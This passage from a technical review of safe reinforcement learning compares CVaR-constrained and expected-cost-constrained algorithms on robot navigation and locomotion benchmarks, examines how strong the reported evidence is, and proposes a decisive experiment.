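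TRC limited the CVaR at $\alpha=0.125$ to 0.025 per step. Kim and Oh explain how to choose $\alpha$ in their later paper on the version that reuses old data. Under the Gaussian assumption, the cost stays within its limit with 95% probability if its mean is 1.645 standard deviations below the limit, and $k(\alpha)$ equals 1.645 when $\alpha$ is about 0.125.

CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian limit the mean cost, so Kim and Oh ran them at limits of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025 and reported the best result. The CVaR methods all used the same limit as TRC. They ran every method with five seeds per task. The violation columns give the mean share of steps spent in hazard zones, with the CVaR in brackets.

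| Method | Point: score | Point: violations | Car: score | Car: violations | Doggo: score | Doggo: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.9 | 0.003 (0.017) | 15.6 | 0.002 (0.016) | 11.1 | 0.004 (0.019) |
| CPO | 8.3 | 0.020 (0.058) | 12.9 | 0.011 (0.041) | 6.0 | 0.021 (0.056) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6.1 | 0.022 (0.060) | 4.2 | 0.023 (0.102) | – | – |
| WCSAC | −0.2 | 0.016 (0.167) | 5.6 | 0.003 (0.067) | 10.5 | 0.001 (0.009) |
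| CPPO | −1.7 | 0.019 (0.124) | −1.2 | 0.006 (0.052) | – | – |

TRC scored highest on all three tasks and had fewer violations than CPO. WCSAC and CPPO, which also limit CVaR, mostly did worse than CPO, so these results favour TRC as an algorithm but don't show that CVaR constraints are better in general.

The score is an episode's reward divided by one plus its number of violations, and it measures tail risk poorly. Suppose two policies both earn 20 in every episode and average ten violations. If the first has ten violations in every episode, it scores $20/11$, or about 1.8. If the second has 100 violations in a tenth of its episodes and none in the rest, it averages about 18, assuming that Kim and Oh scored each episode before averaging. The second policy has a far worse tail but would score about ten times as high.

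The CVaRs in the table come from TRC's own Gaussian formula. Even if we take them at face value, TRC had a heavier tail relative to its mean than CPO did. Its CVaR was 4.8 to 8 times its mean, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 times for CPO. TRC's policies had fewer violations overall, but a strict enough limit on expected cost might have achieved the same.

Kim and Oh may not have tried strict enough limits on expected cost to answer this question. An expected-cost limit of $0.125\times0.025$, or about 0.003, would guarantee that TRC's CVaR limit is met, but the strictest they tried was 0.005. TRC's mean violations were between 0.002 and 0.004. CPO's reported means were all above 0.01, so either its best results came from the loosest limit or it failed to meet a stricter one. This comparison is only approximate because violations and the smooth cost are different quantities.

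A plot for the point robot is more informative, because it shows reward against total violations during training at all three limits. No CPO or TRPO-Lagrangian setting matched TRC's combination of high reward and few violations. The comparison with CPO is reasonably fair, since TRC at $\alpha=1$ has the same constraint as CPO. The plot supports TRC over those particular limits, but it counts every violation during training and doesn't measure the worst episodes of the final policy.

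Kim and Oh also trained policies in simulation and tested them on a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, for ten episodes per method. TRC never hit an obstacle and earned an average reward of 12.5, while CPO hit an obstacle in 4 of its 10 episodes and earned 3.2. WCSAC had no collisions, but its reward was −0.6. The difference in collisions between TRC and CPO is suggestive, but a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time if both methods had the same collision rate. In the later paper, TRC again completed its real-robot test without a failure, while CPO did not.

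The reported 1.93-fold performance improvement from TRC is its average score advantage over the second-best method across the three simulated tasks and the Jackal task. The advantage is 3.91-fold on the Jackal task, and the average without that task is 1.27-fold.

### Changing only the constraint

A cleaner test is to run the same algorithm with and without the tail term. Kim and Oh ran the version of TRC that reuses old data at $\alpha=0.125$ and at $\alpha=1$, where the constraint covers only the mean. Both settings used a limit of 0.025 and five seeds.

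The CVaR and mean-cost versions had similar scores overall, though the mean-cost version scored higher on HalfCheetah, a running task. The CVaR version had fewer violations during training on three of the five simulated tasks and about as many on the other two. But when both limits are set to the same number, the CVaR constraint is stricter by 1.65 standard deviations, and we would expect any tighter limit to reduce violations.

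Kim and Oh also varied $\alpha$ on the point-robot task, and larger values gave policies with more reward and more violations. They didn't try keeping $\alpha$ at 1 and lowering the expected-cost limit instead. If that gave policies with as much reward and as few violations, the tail term would be unnecessary on that task.

Gao and colleagues' EVO earned more reward with a margin fitted to the tail than with a constant margin, but a different constant might have done better.

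Hoang and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian with a CVaR-constrained PPO at $\alpha=0.5$ in two environments, and report better performance and lower cost for the CVaR version. A stricter limit on expected cost might have improved PPO-Lagrangian in the same way, because training often fails to find the best reward available at a given cost. If PPO-Lagrangian had already found it, a stricter limit could not have improved both, since lowering cost would also lower reward.

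The results appear only as training curves, with no measured tail cost. At $\alpha=0.5$ the constraint limits the average cost of the costliest half of episodes, which under the Gaussian formula is only 0.80 standard deviations above the expected cost. That makes it closer to a moderately cautious limit on expected cost than to a limit on rare disasters. WCSAC, the other CVaR method in the comparison, did poorly. Hoang and colleagues' method, SIM, earned more reward at the same expected cost, but it replaces the whole policy update with imitation of good episodes, so the gain may have little to do with CVaR.

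### Comparisons from 2026

Hou and colleagues trained CPPO and three expectation-based methods on the same tasks, with the same cost limits and number of training steps. Their own method, BCPPO, is also a relevant comparison because it limits the mean cost without a CVaR constraint. It also penalizes actions on which its five cost critics disagree. The table shows results for two navigation tasks, with costs given per time step.

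| Task | Method | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal1 | CPPO | 17.1 | 0.021 | 0.053 |
| | BCPPO | 17.4 | 0.123 | 0.173 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 1.461 | 2.013 |
| Button1 | CPPO | 14.2 | 0.177 | 0.275 |
| | BCPPO | 15.3 | 0.152 | 0.254 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 14.8 | 0.997 | 1.353 |

At nearly the same reward, CPPO's CVaR was 38 times lower than PPO-Lagrangian's on Goal1 and about five times lower on Button1. Its mean cost was lower by even larger factors. PPO-Lagrangian incurred far more cost in all its episodes, so the difference in CVaR is not strong support for a CVaR constraint.

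The tail constraint was probably not the main reason for the gap between CPPO and PPO-Lagrangian. On Button1, BCPPO's mean cost and CVaR were both close to CPPO's, although BCPPO never constrained the tail. Hou and colleagues implemented both of these methods themselves but took PPO-Lagrangian from the OmniSafe library, so differences in code and settings may explain much of the gap. They acknowledge that they did not retune the methods together or sweep the cost limits.

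On the two locomotion tasks, CPPO had a lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian but earned 83% less reward on Hopper and 77% less on Ant. Without a sweep over cost limits, we can't tell whether PPO-Lagrangian would have lost as much reward under a stricter limit.

Across all 175 training runs, 18 final policies met the limit on mean cost but had a measured CVaR above the limit. The other 157 either met both limits or exceeded both. Each policy's CVaR is just the cost of its worst episode out of 20, so 18 is a rough count. It still suggests that, with this artificial cost, most unsafe policies also exceeded the limit on the mean.

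Tetteh and Fleming report the most direct evidence for the sceptical view. They replaced OQ-SAC's penalty on predicted CVaR with a penalty of the same weight on predicted mean cost, and tested it on HalfCheetah and Hopper, where cost counts the steps on which a robot exceeds a speed limit. The mean-cost version kept the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ within the limit of 25 on all three seeds for each task. On Hopper it also earned more reward than the original OQ-SAC.

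They also trained Lagrangian methods with lower mean-cost targets. On the same two tasks, these methods too produced policies with a safe tail and good reward, although the runs used only one seed. WCSAC, which is designed to limit CVaR, kept the tail within the limit on HalfCheetah but not on Hopper.

This is probably because these robots can run well with almost no cost. OQ-SAC's mean cost was 0 on HalfCheetah and 0.1 on Hopper, and a policy with almost no cost can't have a costly tail. On the denser navigation tasks, none of the tested methods kept the tail within the limit, whether they constrained the mean or the CVaR. So neither group of tasks tests the case that most favours CVaR, where some cost is unavoidable and the agent can choose how to spread it across episodes.

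### An experiment that would decide

None of these comparisons tests a range of both kinds of limit in the same algorithm and measures the tail of the cost distribution after training. A decisive experiment would do this with one on-policy algorithm, limiting the mean cost in some runs and the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ in others, with the same code, batch size and number of training steps. Both versions would receive the accumulated cost as an input, because a policy may need it to meet a static CVaR limit efficiently.

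If the goal is a CVaR of at most 25, the expected-cost limits should run from 25 down to 2.5. Meeting the 2.5 limit guarantees a low enough CVaR, so lower limits are useful only if training misses its limit. The CVaR limits should also cover a range, such as 10 to 50, because a biased tail estimate can make training settle above or below the stated limit. Testing a range keeps this error from deciding the comparison.

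After training, the experimenters would freeze every policy and run it on enough fresh episodes to estimate its CVaR accurately. They would then plot reward against this estimate, with one curve for each kind of constraint. If the curves coincide, a stricter limit on expected cost works as well as a CVaR limit. If the CVaR-limit curve is higher, the vertical gap at a CVaR of 25 is the extra reward gained by using the CVaR limit.

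Two of the tasks should have known answers. On a task like IcyLake's choice between snow and ice, with higher reward on the ice, a working CVaR method should outperform a stricter limit on expected cost. On a task where fewer than a tenth of episodes have any cost, the two constraints are the same apart from a factor of ten, so a gap between their curves would suggest a difference in estimation or tuning.

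The experiment would need more seeds than usual. In Hou and colleagues' Goal1 results, the standard deviation of reward between seeds was 6 to 7, and average rewards were 17 to 19. With five seeds per method, a standard test would reliably detect only a difference of about 12 or more. Detecting a difference of 3 at a single pair of limits would take about 80 seeds per method. Comparing the average heights of two curves with six limits each would reduce this to about 13 seeds per limit.

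The experimenters should also compare the methods using the same total amount of training. A designer may have to train several policies to find the right expected-cost limit, choose one by testing the tails of their cost distributions, and then confirm the choice on new episodes. A CVaR constraint could in principle reach the target in one run, but only if its tail estimate is accurate enough that the designer doesn't have to search over CVaR limits as well.
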